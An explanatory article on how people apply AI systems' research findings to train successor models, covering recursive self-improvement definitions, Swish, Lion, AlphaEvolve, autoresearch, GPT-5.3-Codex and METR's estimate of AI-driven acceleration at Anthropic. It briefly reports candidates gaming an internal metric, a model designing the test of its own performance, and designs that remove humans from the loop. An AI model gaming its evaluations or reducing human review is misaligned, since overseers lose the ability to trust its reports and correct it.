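# When people apply an AI system's research findings to train its successor

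## How does a finding from a frozen AI model reach its successor?

Companies that develop large AI models use their current models to help build the next ones. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, says in the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next. The older model does not change during this work, and often it does no training itself. People evaluate what it produced and use what is good to make the newer model.

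### Weights, training and frozen models

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding assistants, consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed recipe for combining them with the text a user types in. Two models with the same recipe but different weights behave differently.

Nobody writes the weights by hand. A training run sets them, usually starting from random values. The computer passes a batch of text through the model, measures how badly the model predicted it (this measure of error is the loss), works out for every weight which direction of change would lower the loss, and moves each weight slightly that way. In the plainest version, one step is

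w_new = w_old − η × g

where w is a weight, g is the slope of the loss with respect to that weight, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. A large run repeats this many thousands of times, over weeks or months.

When a training run ends, developers normally fix the model's weights and put it to use. This frozen model can answer millions of requests without its weights changing. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, compares it to a human expert who can no longer form long-term memories because of a drug. The expert learns nothing lasting but can still solve hard problems in science. Learning and competence normally go together in people, but AI developers routinely separate them. A successor is a later model that developers train using an earlier model's work.

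### One finding, from question to successor

A learning-rate schedule is a rule that sets the learning rate, η, for each step of a training run. A common schedule raises η briefly at the start and then lowers it smoothly. Large steps make faster progress but can overshoot, so smaller ones are better for settling, though they take longer. A better schedule reaches a lower loss with the same computing power. Suppose a laboratory finds one with the help of a frozen assistant. The laboratory, the schedule and the figures in this example are invented.

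The process begins when someone asks the assistant a question. For example, a researcher might notice that the loss barely changed during the middle third of the last large training run and ask what could be done about it. The question could also come from an agent (a model inside a program that lets it run code and use tools) that the laboratory has set up to search old training logs for waste.

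The assistant proposes holding the learning rate η high for 80 percent of the training steps, then lowering it steeply. The researcher could have thought of this herself. Who proposed this makes no difference to the successor, because the schedule is the same function of time either way.

The next step is a small experiment, because nobody wants to risk an untested schedule on the most expensive run of the year. A person or an agent trains twenty small models, ten with the old schedule and ten with the new. If an agent does this, it has already trained models, even though the laboratory will discard them, so "the AI did no training" may be true of the successor but not of the experiments behind it. Most ideas fail at this stage. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, interviewed two of the most active contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public effort to train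 a small language model ever faster. According to The Decoder, they had spent most of their time on ideas that did not work, and METR estimated, with great uncertainty, that each one-percent speedup took about 16 hours of human work.

A person, another model, or a script with a set threshold has to evaluate the result. The new schedule ends at an average loss of 3.07, compared with 3.10 for the old one, and runs that differ only in their random starting values vary by about 0.01, so the gap looks real for small models. Whether it holds in a model a thousand times larger is a matter of judgement, unless someone pays for a medium-sized test.

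Adoption is the decision to use the schedule in the full run. The training team has a dozen candidate changes, some of which may interfere with one another, and it adopts four. In practice, someone adopts a change by editing a configuration file, though a laboratory could give a machine permission to make that edit.

A person starts the full training run by typing a command, or scheduling software starts it when chips become available. Computers then do all the arithmetic, whichever route the finding took. "People trained the model" can therefore only mean that people chose the settings and started the run.

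The successor may share no weights with the assistant, and perhaps only eight lines of code passed from one to the other. The developers test the successor and fix its weights, and one development cycle is complete when the researcher begins using it for her next question. The successor is not necessarily a better research assistant. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that a change to one component need not improve a system's general research ability, and the laboratory might have used the saving to make a cheaper model of the same quality.

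### The direct route and the indirect route

The invented laboratory took the indirect route, in which a frozen model produces a finding and people put it into a training run. On the direct route, an AI system itself starts or carries out the training. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, describes a case called A-Evolve-Training, in which a system managed the post-training (further training of an existing model) of a model with 30 billion weights. Over four rounds and several weeks, the system proposed changes to the data and recipe, launched the runs, processed the evaluations and selected what to keep, with no person in the loop. The result scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard where the best human entry had 0.87. Partway through, candidates were reaching record highs on the system's internal metric without improving on the external target,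 so the system revised its search to count the misleading metric against a candidate. People had still set the objective and the range of changes the system could search.

Both routes go through the same stages but differ at adoption and at the start of the run, and a laboratory can automate those two stages one at a time. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026), which presents a design for a self-improving system, describes a range from a person at every decision point, to a person who controls only the scheduler, to full automation. The design keeps people out of bulk work such as synthesising thousands of records, where they would slow the process without adding judgement. People make only the few decisions per round that benefit from judgement, and even this arrangement is intended as a step towards full automation.

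### The laboratory as the unit

Draw a boundary around the frozen model alone and there is no loop. Questions go in, answers come out, and the weights stay as they were. Draw it around the whole laboratory and the picture changes. Let M(n) be the model of generation n, F(n) the findings from its work that people adopt, and H(n) everything else that goes into the next run, such as human ideas, data and chips. Then

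M(n+1) = T(F(n), H(n)),

where T stands for training. Since F(n) depends on M(n), so does M(n+1). That is a recursion, although no model ever touches its own weights. The human step sits between M(n) and F(n). It can delay findings or let fewer of them through, but it cuts the dependence only if people turn everything down.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) builds its mathematical model at this level and allows the system to include human researchers. The model includes a delay between an advance in AI capability and the faster research that results, and it assumes that only part of the potential gain survives the development pipeline. The size of that part is a separate matter from the number of people involved. A laboratory full of people can pass on most of what its AI contributes if it evaluates and integrates the work efficiently, while a highly autonomous workflow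 passes on little if its outputs fail evaluation or never reach a successor. How much each cycle contributes to the next determines whether the loop then speeds up by itself, which researchers at METR (2026) want to know in order to forecast capabilities.

Seven years earlier, Drexler had argued that advances in AI would let people automate AI research bit by bit, because the parts not yet automated are human tasks, and AI advances let people automate such tasks incrementally. This doesn't require a system that modifies itself, since a system can help build another with new capabilities while staying unchanged. Drexler adds that a central development process can pool experience from many copies of a system, use far more computing power than any one copy has, and test the product before release. His scheme allows human developers in any role, and he expected the definition of new search spaces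 to depend on human insight "for some time to come". A-Evolve-Training, whose search space was specified by humans, still fits that expectation.

His later essay, *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, calls the process "human-mediated feedback" and gives an example from before language models. Researchers once derived by hand the gradients needed for training, and had to do so again for each family of models. Software such as Theano automated this work and opened deep learning to many more people, some of whom went on to build better tools.

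### Judgement, checking and the start button

"A human in the loop" can mean at least three contributions, and any one can easily occur without the others. The researcher who wondered about the flat stretch in the loss judged what to try, whoever decided that the difference between 3.07 and 3.10 was real checked the result, and whoever typed the command only started the run. If the person at the keyboard approves whatever arrives, removing her changes the timing a little but not the successor's weights. She has a veto, but it matters only if she has grounds and time to use it.

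The survey by Chen and colleagues sorts systems by what they improve and by who validates the improvement. With a human *in* the loop, a person reviews each change. With a human *on* the loop, the signal of improvement is automatic, and people audit outcomes and control deployment. In a closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies its own changes without human review. Most of the work they surveyed has a human on the loop. The scale takes the objective as given, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, so a laboratory where people choose every research question and machines do the rest would count as closed.

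They also divide the judgement of what to try. Rating an existing proposal is similar to checking, and researchers can test how well models do it. On SoundnessBench, a set of 1,099 proposals reconstructed from submissions to a machine-learning conference, twelve leading models were too optimistic. Coming up with a question and noticing when it is no longer worth the effort are different tasks, so a loop with an excellent checker can still go on optimising something that should have been dropped.

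Drexler divides the human role differently, into participation, guidance and monitoring. Participation happens inside the research loop and may delay it. Guidance means setting objectives and assessing results, and monitoring means watching for danger. He argues that both can continue alongside the loop without delaying it. This works for a team that reviews the direction of research every month while experiments continue. It does not cover the adoption decision in the learning-rate example, which counts as participation by his definitions because the full run waits until somebody approves.

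### Which definitions of recursive self-improvement count the indirect route?

The idea goes back to the statistician Irving John Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, often dated to 1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine "could design even better machines", and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good did not specify who builds the better machine, and his argument does not require a program to rewrite itself. He also added the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control, which puts it in the role of an adviser. His argument therefore covers the indirect route, though it assumes a machine far more capable than the learning-rate example needs.

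Later authors kept the idea but disagreed about its limits. In *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham (2026) traced the vocabulary from Good onwards and found that most terms appear in only one publication. "Recursive self-improvement" is one of the few that spread, but it has no common meaning. According to the Los Angeles Times article, some companies apply it to any case in which AI feeds into model improvement, and others only to full autonomy.

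The widest definitions of recursive self-improvement clearly include the indirect route. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) applies the term to AI that aids its own research and development, which yields better systems that aid it further. There, "self" means only that the process refers back to itself. Drexler's essay uses an even wider definition, since it includes Theano, which was a software library rather than a model.

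*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) sets a harder test, which can be met even if people take part throughout. The successor that a system helps to build must itself be better at the next round of improvement, achieving a similar gain with less effort or a bigger gain with the same resources. The same must hold for each later successor, so a single better schedule would not be enough.

An older, software-centred tradition fits less well. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015) requires a system that "gets better at getting better" and suggests "Recursive Source-code Improvement" as an alternative name. Because a frozen model doesn't improve and only the laboratory around it does, the indirect route meets this requirement only if the laboratory counts as the system.

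The strictest definitions require full automation. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves "full" recursive self-improvement for systems that can build their own successors entirely, and Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) quotes the company on versions of its model Claude being built by the previous version "without human involvement". In *RSI for AI*, the blogger billshope1 writes, "A loop that requires a human to close it is not recursive", and calls such a loop human-directed acceleration. Elon Musk has said that each of xAI's Grok models is built by the one before, while conceding that people still take part, so readers can't tell from the word "built" alone which definition a speaker has in mind.

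The choice of definition also determines which theoretical limits apply. Several of the formal results that Chen and colleagues review concern systems that train on their own output. Such systems tend to degrade without an outside signal, which people and experiments supply on the indirect route. Chen and colleagues note that none of the results in their survey limits what AI assistance can achieve in combination with human direction.

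## Which machine-made findings have people already used to build models?

The earliest well-documented real counterparts to the hypothetical learning-rate schedule predate language models that could write useful code. Researchers at Google used programs to search for better parts for neural networks, then read the results and put the best parts into models by hand.

### Swish and Lion

Each layer of a neural network computes weighted sums of its inputs, then applies a fixed curve, called the activation function, to each sum. In 2017 the usual choice was ReLU, max(x, 0), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. People had designed many alternatives by hand, but none had replaced ReLU because their gains varied too much from model to model.

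Ramachandran, Zoph and Le (2017), in *Searching for Activation Functions*, automated the design of these functions. They listed simple operations, such as squaring, taking a sine or multiplying two numbers, and had a program combine them into formulas. When there were few possible combinations, the program tried them all. Larger search spaces held about a trillion, so the researchers trained a neural network to propose formulas that scored well. The system scored each formula by training a small image classifier with it and measuring the classifier's accuracy.

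The researchers then tried eight of the best new functions in three larger networks. Six of them still worked well, and two matched or beat ReLU in all three networks. Ramachandran and colleagues chose between those two on the strength of early experiments, and named the winner Swish:

f(x) = x · sigmoid(βx), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

and β is either a constant or another number for training to set. Replacing ReLU with Swish raised accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, by 0.9 percent in one network and 0.6 percent in another. For comparison, a year of tuning and enlarging by hand had added 1.3 percent to the second network's family. The change takes one line of code, and Google's TensorFlow library soon included Swish as a built-in function.

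The search's result was only partly new. With β = 1, Swish is identical to a function that Elfwing and colleagues had already proposed for a different kind of learning. *Activation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) credits them with that case but still counts Swish as the first activation function to come from an automated search. Much of Ramachandran and colleagues' contribution was evidence that the function works in many large networks.

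Lion is an optimizer, the rule that turns slopes into changes of the weights. The training step given earlier is the simplest such rule. Most large models use AdamW, a more elaborate rule that keeps two running averages for every weight. In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) wrote AdamW as a short program and used an evolutionary search to alter it. The search kept a population of 1,000 programs. In each cycle it drew two at random, copied the better one, and inserted, deleted or changed one line of the copy. The copy then replaced the oldest program in the population.

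Each program was scored by using it to train a small model for at most 20 minutes on one chip. A single search generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs over about three days on 100 chips, but only a tenth needed to be run because the rest duplicated earlier ones. For comparison, the researchers also sampled more than two million programs at random, and the best was clearly worse than AdamW.

The real tasks could be over 10,000 times larger than the small ones. In many searches the programs went on improving on the small task after they had begun to get worse on a larger one, so the researchers tested promising candidates on a series of bigger tasks and then simplified what survived. The program that came out of the search and selection divided a number by its own absolute value, a roundabout way of keeping only its sign, and it contained an arcsine that Lion, the simplified version, does without.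 With the default settings, Lion is

u = sign(0.9m + 0.1g)

w_new = w − η(u + λw)

m_new = 0.99m + 0.01g

where g and η are the slope and the learning rate as before, m is a running average of past slopes, and λ sets a steady pull of the weights towards zero. Apart from that pull, every weight moves by the same amount, up or down. Lion also needs less memory than AdamW because it stores one average per weight instead of two.

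How much Lion helps depends on the task. On one large image dataset, it cut the computing needed for pre-training, the first and longest phase of training, to as little as a fifth. On some large language and image-text datasets, Chen, Liang and colleagues found no statistically significant difference from AdamW. Google later used Lion in its commercial model for predicting clicks on search ads. For language models, *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) still treats it as an open question whether results from small tasks carry over to full-scale training, with the answer depending on how closely the small tasks resemble it.

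### AlphaEvolve and the training of Gemini

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, uses a language model to propose changes to programs, whereas the search behind Lion made its changes at random. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop that starts when a person supplies a working program, marks the parts that the system may change, and writes an evaluation function. This function gives any candidate program one or more scores, where higher is better.

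The system then builds a prompt from earlier programs and their scores, plus instructions and any background the person has added. A language model takes the prompt and returns an edit, which specifies a passage to find and the code to replace it with. The system applies the edit, runs the evaluation function on the new program, and stores the program and its score in a database. Later prompts draw on this database, which keeps a varied selection of programs as well as the top scorers so that the search doesn't settle too early on one approach. To save computing time, the system can run easy tests first and use tests that need more computation only on candidates that pass.

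Gemini 2.0 Flash, the faster of the system's two models, supplied many ideas, and Gemini 2.0 Pro supplied fewer but better ones. Both models stayed frozen during a search, while what the system learned accumulated in the database and reached them through the prompt. When Novikov and colleagues replaced the pair with a single small model, they got worse results on a matrix-multiplication problem. This suggests that a better Gemini would produce better findings for the next Gemini.

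The finding used in Gemini's own development concerns a kernel, a short program that runs one operation very fast on a particular chip. Training a language model consists largely of multiplying big grids of numbers, and the kernel splits each multiplication into smaller blocks called tiles. Badly chosen tiles leave the chip idle while it loads data. The best tile size depends on the shape of the grids, the chip's memory and the surrounding operations, so engineers either search for it for every new shape or write a rule of thumb that covers all shapes, which can take months.

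AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule for choosing tiles by proposing code and measuring its running time on real TPUs, Google's own AI chips. The team collected grid shapes from the kernel's users, gave the system half of them for the search, and kept the other half to test whether the winning rule worked on new shapes. Wrong answers were not a concern, because the rule changes only how the kernel divides up the multiplication.

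With the new rule, the kernel ran 23 percent faster on average than with the rule that experts had designed, and Gemini's total training time fell by 1 percent. A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast needs about 19 percent less time. If that saved 1 percent of the total, the kernel must have taken up only about 5 percent of training time, so even an infinitely fast version could not have saved more than that.

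Google put the rule into production. Novikov and colleagues describe this as Gemini optimising its own training, though they do not say which version first benefited. A 1 percent saving would shorten a 100-day run by one day, or allow slightly more training in the same time. The saving in engineers' time may have mattered more. Novikov and colleagues report that it fell from several months to days, while Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), says it fell from weeks to days.

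People chose what to try and wrote the evaluation functions, as well as deciding what to deploy. Novikov told VentureBeat, in *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code*, that the team looks for critical pieces where a speedup would have as much impact as possible. Writing the evaluation function can take longer than the search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), which covers the system's use in mathematics, reports that experts worked for many months to discover the hidden constraints and rewards that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

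Other findings from AlphaEvolve helped AI development less directly. One is a formula of a few lines for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. The team developed it in a simulator, tested it on recent workloads that the search had not used, and rolled it out everywhere. Measurements after the rollout matched the simulation, and the formula recovers on average 0.7 percent of the company's computing capacity. The system also removed unnecessary bits from a circuit in an upcoming TPU, and chip designers checked the change. That gain is harder to credit to AlphaEvolve, because design software used later in the process found the same improvement independently. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a progress report from May of that year, reports that the company was by then regularly using the system to design its next generation of TPUs. The method has also worked outside the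 laboratory that built it. According to the same report, the payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models.

*KernelEvolve* (2025) presents a system at Meta that, like Google's, automates kernel development. Its kernels ran 1.5 to 2 times as fast on production workloads and took hours to develop instead of weeks. These are speedups of individual operations, like AlphaEvolve's 23 percent, so the saving for a whole model would be smaller.

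### Autoresearch: an agent that trains small models

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, an independent researcher who was among OpenAI's first employees, released a program called autoresearch. According to An Open Book on Recursive Self-improvement's *autoresearch* (2026), a guide on a personal website, three files matter. The first prepares the data and measures results, and an AI agent does not change it. The second contains a small language model and its training code, which the agent may rewrite freely. The third is a page of plain-English instructions and is the only file the person edits.

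The agent, which can be any capable coding assistant, changes the training code and trains the model for five minutes. It then measures how well the model predicts text it was not trained on. If the score has improved, the agent keeps the change. Otherwise, it restores the old code and tries something else. Because every run lasts the same time, the test fairly compares bigger models that learn more per step with smaller ones that take more steps. The agent runs about 100 experiments a night on one graphics chip.

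In *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, Kahn (2026) reported for Fortune on a two-day run in which the agent carried out 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a larger but still fairly small model, which trained 11 percent faster. Tobias Lütke, chief executive of Shopify, said he tried the program on a model for internal company data and gained 19 percent after 37 experiments overnight.

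In Autoresearch, an agent applies its own findings directly at small scale. It starts the training runs, reads the scores and decides what to keep without a person. Only the transfer to the larger model involved Karpathy. The agent's own weights stayed fixed, and the models it trained are much smaller than the one it runs on. As Kahn points out, the agent was not refining its own training. For that to happen, a laboratory would have to find that the same changes help at full scale and then use them in the agent's successor.

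Karpathy expects the large laboratories to do this. He proposes that many agents tune small models together and that the best ideas be tried on larger and larger models, while "humans (optionally) contribute on the edges". He concedes that this is harder at scale, because his training code had 630 lines and the code for a leading model is vastly longer.

The 11 percent figure is more reliable than the count of 20. An agent that tries 700 changes and keeps whatever scores better will keep some that did so only by chance, and according to the guide, nobody has analysed how much the scores vary by chance. Testing on a larger model guards against this to some extent, since lucky gains on the small model would not carry over. Still, this is one result from one person, on a model far smaller than commercial ones.

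Some critics said Karpathy had rediscovered AutoML, the older family of automated searches that includes the work on Swish and Lion. He replied that those methods were far weaker, because his agent is a language model that can write any code, learn from earlier experiments and look things up on the internet. Both approaches use small tests and an automatic score, but a language model can also form a hypothesis about why a change might help, which the search behind Lion could not do.

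### GPT-5.3-Codex and its own development

The best-known claim that a model helped to build itself comes from OpenAI's release announcement of 5 February, *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026). It calls this coding model the company's first that was "instrumental in creating itself". Staff used early versions to improve the training of later ones. The early versions and the finished model have different weights, so this is a case of a predecessor helping a successor, though both belong to one project and the gap between them is much shorter than between two releases.

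Some of Codex's help could have affected the new model's weights. Researchers used it to monitor and debug the training run, track patterns during training and propose fixes. Codex also built applications that let them see exactly how the new model's behaviour differed from earlier models', but these applications could affect the weights only if someone acted on what they saw.

Much of the rest involved running the finished model. Engineers used Codex to adapt the harness, the software that feeds a model its context and runs its tools, and to find out why stored results were being reused less often than they should have been. During the launch, Codex adjusted the number of chips as traffic rose and fell. This work was useful, but it didn't change the model's weights.

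A model can also supply evidence about itself. A researcher wanted to know how much more work GPT-5.3-Codex did in each turn of a conversation. The model wrote simple text-matching rules to detect clarifying questions, satisfied replies and the like, ran them over all the session logs, and reported that users were happier and that the new model made more progress per turn. Because the model designed the test of its own performance, someone would need to check the rules against a sample of real conversations before relying on the result.

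OpenAI gives no figure for how much faster the development went. The 25 percent in the announcement refers to how fast the model runs for users. OpenAI also doesn't count the fixes that Codex proposed or those that the team adopted, and it writes that the uses are too varied to list completely. Futurism, in *Creation Myth*, therefore read the claim as help with development and not as recursive self-improvement. Codex's help could still qualify as recursive self-improvement under the wider definitions described earlier, if the improved model then gave better help with the next one.

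### Automatic scores and missing records

The findings with a published gain all came from searches that a computer could score automatically, so people did not have to look at the failures. The search for Lion ran more than 20,000 programs for every round that its designers had to examine, and Karpathy had 20 changes to consider after 700 experiments. People mostly had to run a second test, on a larger model or on cases that the search had not used. Debugging a training run has no comparable score, so an engineer has to judge each suggestion, and there is no obvious number to report afterwards.

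The form of a finding also affects how easily people adopt it. Swish takes one line of code, Lion takes a few, and AlphaEvolve's scheduling formula fits in a short function. Novikov and colleagues chose code over a neural network for scheduling Google's jobs because code performed better and because engineers can read it, predict what it will do and repair it. Chen, Liang and colleagues similarly argue against optimizers that are themselves neural networks, because these are usually trained on a few small tasks and work poorly on much larger models.

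This leaves out much research. Novikov and colleagues state that AlphaEvolve cannot handle problems that need experiments done by hand. Even where a score exists, it can mislead. The searches for Lion, for example, improved results on small tasks at the expense of larger ones. People still have to decide which problems are worth a search and whether the score measures what they care about.

Little has been published about the findings used in the largest commercial models. In 2025, Google DeepMind reported one kernel and its 1 percent saving in Gemini's training. Its progress report a year later called AlphaEvolve a core component of the company's infrastructure but gave no new training figure. OpenAI described only the kinds of help it got from AI. Neither company has listed the machine-made findings that went into a particular model, or those that its staff tested and rejected. The published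 cases may also overrepresent successes and findings that competitors can't easily use, such as a tiling rule for Google's own chips. Because the 1 percent saving comes from one finding, the combined effect of all the findings in a current model could be much larger.

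## How much faster is development when AI assists and people stay in charge?

Companies publish so few of the findings they get from their models that outsiders cannot add up the effects. METR instead measured how fast one company's models were improving and then looked for the cause. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, METR estimates that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was by then improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guesses that most of the increase came from the company's own use of AI.

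People were still running the research. Anthropic told METR that AI sped up the work mainly by assisting staff rather than by working fully autonomously, though METR saw some signs that autonomous work would soon play a larger role.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis. It also held about 15 interviews with key staff. METR and Anthropic agreed on the topics beforehand and left out the most sensitive ones.

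The data included test scores for unreleased models, records of Anthropic's training efficiency, the computing power used in each area of training, headcount, staff surveys and counts of code. METR also read internal documents about research that AI had done autonomously. Two of Anthropic's best-informed researchers on the subject met often with METR's team and did some of the analysis. But Anthropic withheld a few items as too sensitive, and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or to the unreleased models.

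METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. It described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to state its main conclusions and disclose which ones relied on redacted material. It adds that much of this material had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it would not have settled every question.

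Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining what drives the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace in the coming weeks. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, which gave it a commercial interest in how its progress looked. METR had no such interest but depended on Anthropic for the data.

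### The index behind the estimate

METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks, and any one benchmark is informative only for a while, because early models score near zero on it and later ones near 100 percent. The Epoch index puts many benchmarks on a single scale. It assigns each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and chooses these numbers so that the following formula comes as close as possible to the scores that models really got:

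expected score = sigmoid(a × (C − D))

The sigmoid is the same S-shaped function that appears in Swish, and a is a number for each benchmark that sets how steeply scores rise with capability. As an invented example, suppose a is 0.1, an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 110, and a hard one has a difficulty of 150. A model with a capability of 140 should score 95 percent on the easy benchmark and 27 percent on the hard one. A successor with a capability of 150 should score 98 and 50 percent. The successor's ten-point gain on the index corresponds to a rise of only 3 percentage points on the easy benchmark, but 23 on the hard one.

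METR compared the slope of a line plotting the capability of Anthropic's models against their dates, before and after October 2025. The later slope was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so the models gained about as much in one year as they previously had in two. This doesn't mean they became twice as capable, because index points have no natural unit and only their rate of change has a clear meaning.

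The increase is clearest in models that the public has not seen. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. They make it harder to believe that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the pace otherwise stayed the same, which one could still argue from the released models alone. They are also why METR's estimate is higher than the 1.7 that Anthropic had given shortly before in the system card (the technical document that accompanies a release) for its Haiku 5.5 model, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports.

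### How firm is the doubling?

The confidence interval covers only part of the uncertainty. When METR varied its choices in the analysis, the estimate ranged from 1.1, hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. When it included models from all developers, the result was 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offers two explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, making the recent rise look steeper than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. The first explanation supports the lower figure. If the second is right, the comparison with other companies is misleading and 1.9 is probably closer for Anthropic.

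The index also favours tasks with answers that are easy to verify. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR cautions the acceleration might be limited to tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and not extend to messier work. Deciding which question to pursue is messy work, so this matters for a company that wants its next model to be a better researcher.

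Infobae mentions two further cautions. Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case a return to a normal pace would look like acceleration. But the estimate may be too low if automating more research tasks speeds up progress further. METR's team did not fully agree on how to read the evidence. Overall, the team judges that progress is about 2 times the earlier rate, but it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

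Trends of this kind can also steepen for reasons other than help from AI, so a steeper trend alone doesn't show that AI assistance caused the change. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

### How much of the increase comes from AI?

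METR is confident that computing power did not cause the acceleration. Larger training runs normally produce better models, and Anthropic was using more computing power each year, but that growth had not sped up when the models' progress did. More staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, and METR believes that causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains that such causes cannot account for how long the acceleration has lasted.

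METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent. That percentage applies to the increase in the rate of progress, not to all of Anthropic's progress. If the rate rose from 1 to 1.9, the increase is 0.9, and 80 percent of that is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.7. If the rate rose only to 1.4, the lower estimate, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.3.

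Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80 percent figure, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement. The 1.9 figure is easier to assess because METR could publish the index results and describe how the estimate changes with the method. Readers can therefore accept the acceleration but doubt its cause without contradicting any published evidence. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed an early-warning threshold in the company's safety policy.

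### Anthropic's figures for its own staff

Anthropic had earlier reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day into the company's software in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Claude wrote more than 80 percent of that code, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. The higher figure in the headline is an estimate by the company's leaders that also counts scripts and experiments. Anthropic writes that the eightfold increase is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

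In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 employees how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, and the median answer was four times as much. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. By October, staff who answered informal Slack polls put their gain from the best internal model at about 12 times, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months before. METR called these polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and because faster individuals do not make the whole company faster by the same factor.

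METR (2026) had already argued in May, in a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, that the staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. It criticised the number of people asked, how coarse the questions were and how Anthropic had framed them, and cited its own research on how badly people estimate such gains.

AI changes which tasks people take on, which is one reason for the gap between output and progress. Anthropic studied 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and found that 27 percent of their work with Claude consisted of tasks they would not otherwise have done, as HotNews.ro's *O companie evaluată la 350 de miliarde de dolari* reports. Some of those tasks may have been valuable, but people had presumably skipped many of them because they were not worth the time. If an engineer finishes such a task in ten minutes instead of a day, counting that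 as a day of useful work gained overstates the benefit.

A newer measure is the share of research that AI leads. In a September 2026 post about measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic wrote that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. Claude still works under human supervision when it leads, and the company used its own models to make the ratings. The index does not measure speed, so research could be going much faster or hardly faster at all, depending on what staff do with the time and whether the work Claude leads was holding up the rest. Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extended Anthropic's data and concluded that Claude would be leading the company's research by the middle of 2027, though that is a long projection from only a few months of data.

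### From eight times the code to faster research

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to estimate how much more research an eightfold increase in code represents. The estimate is his own opinion, and some of his colleagues disagree with it. Claude checked the mathematics, but no second person did.

He treats a researcher's output, Y, as a combination of code, c, and everything else, e, such as thinking, writing and discussion:

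Y = c^β × e^(1−β)

Here β is the share of working time that researchers spent on code before AI. This is a Cobb-Douglas function, which economists use for products that need more than one input. Suppose that the amount of code rises eightfold and everything else stays the same. Output then rises by 8^β. If researchers used to spend half their time on code, β is 0.5, and

uplift = 8^0.5 = √8 ≈ 2.83

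so each researcher achieves nearly three times as much as without AI. Kwa chose one half because it was about the median of what people he asked found reasonable, and he is quite unsure about it. The choice matters a great deal. By the same formula, a share of 30 percent would give an uplift of 1.9 and a share of 70 percent would give 4.3.

The formula also assumes that code can replace other work to a particular degree. Kwa tested other degrees with a more general function. Its elasticity of substitution is low when code is of little use without more thinking, and high when researchers can get nearly the same value from code alone.

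| Elasticity of substitution | Speed-up per hour of coding | Time now spent on code | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

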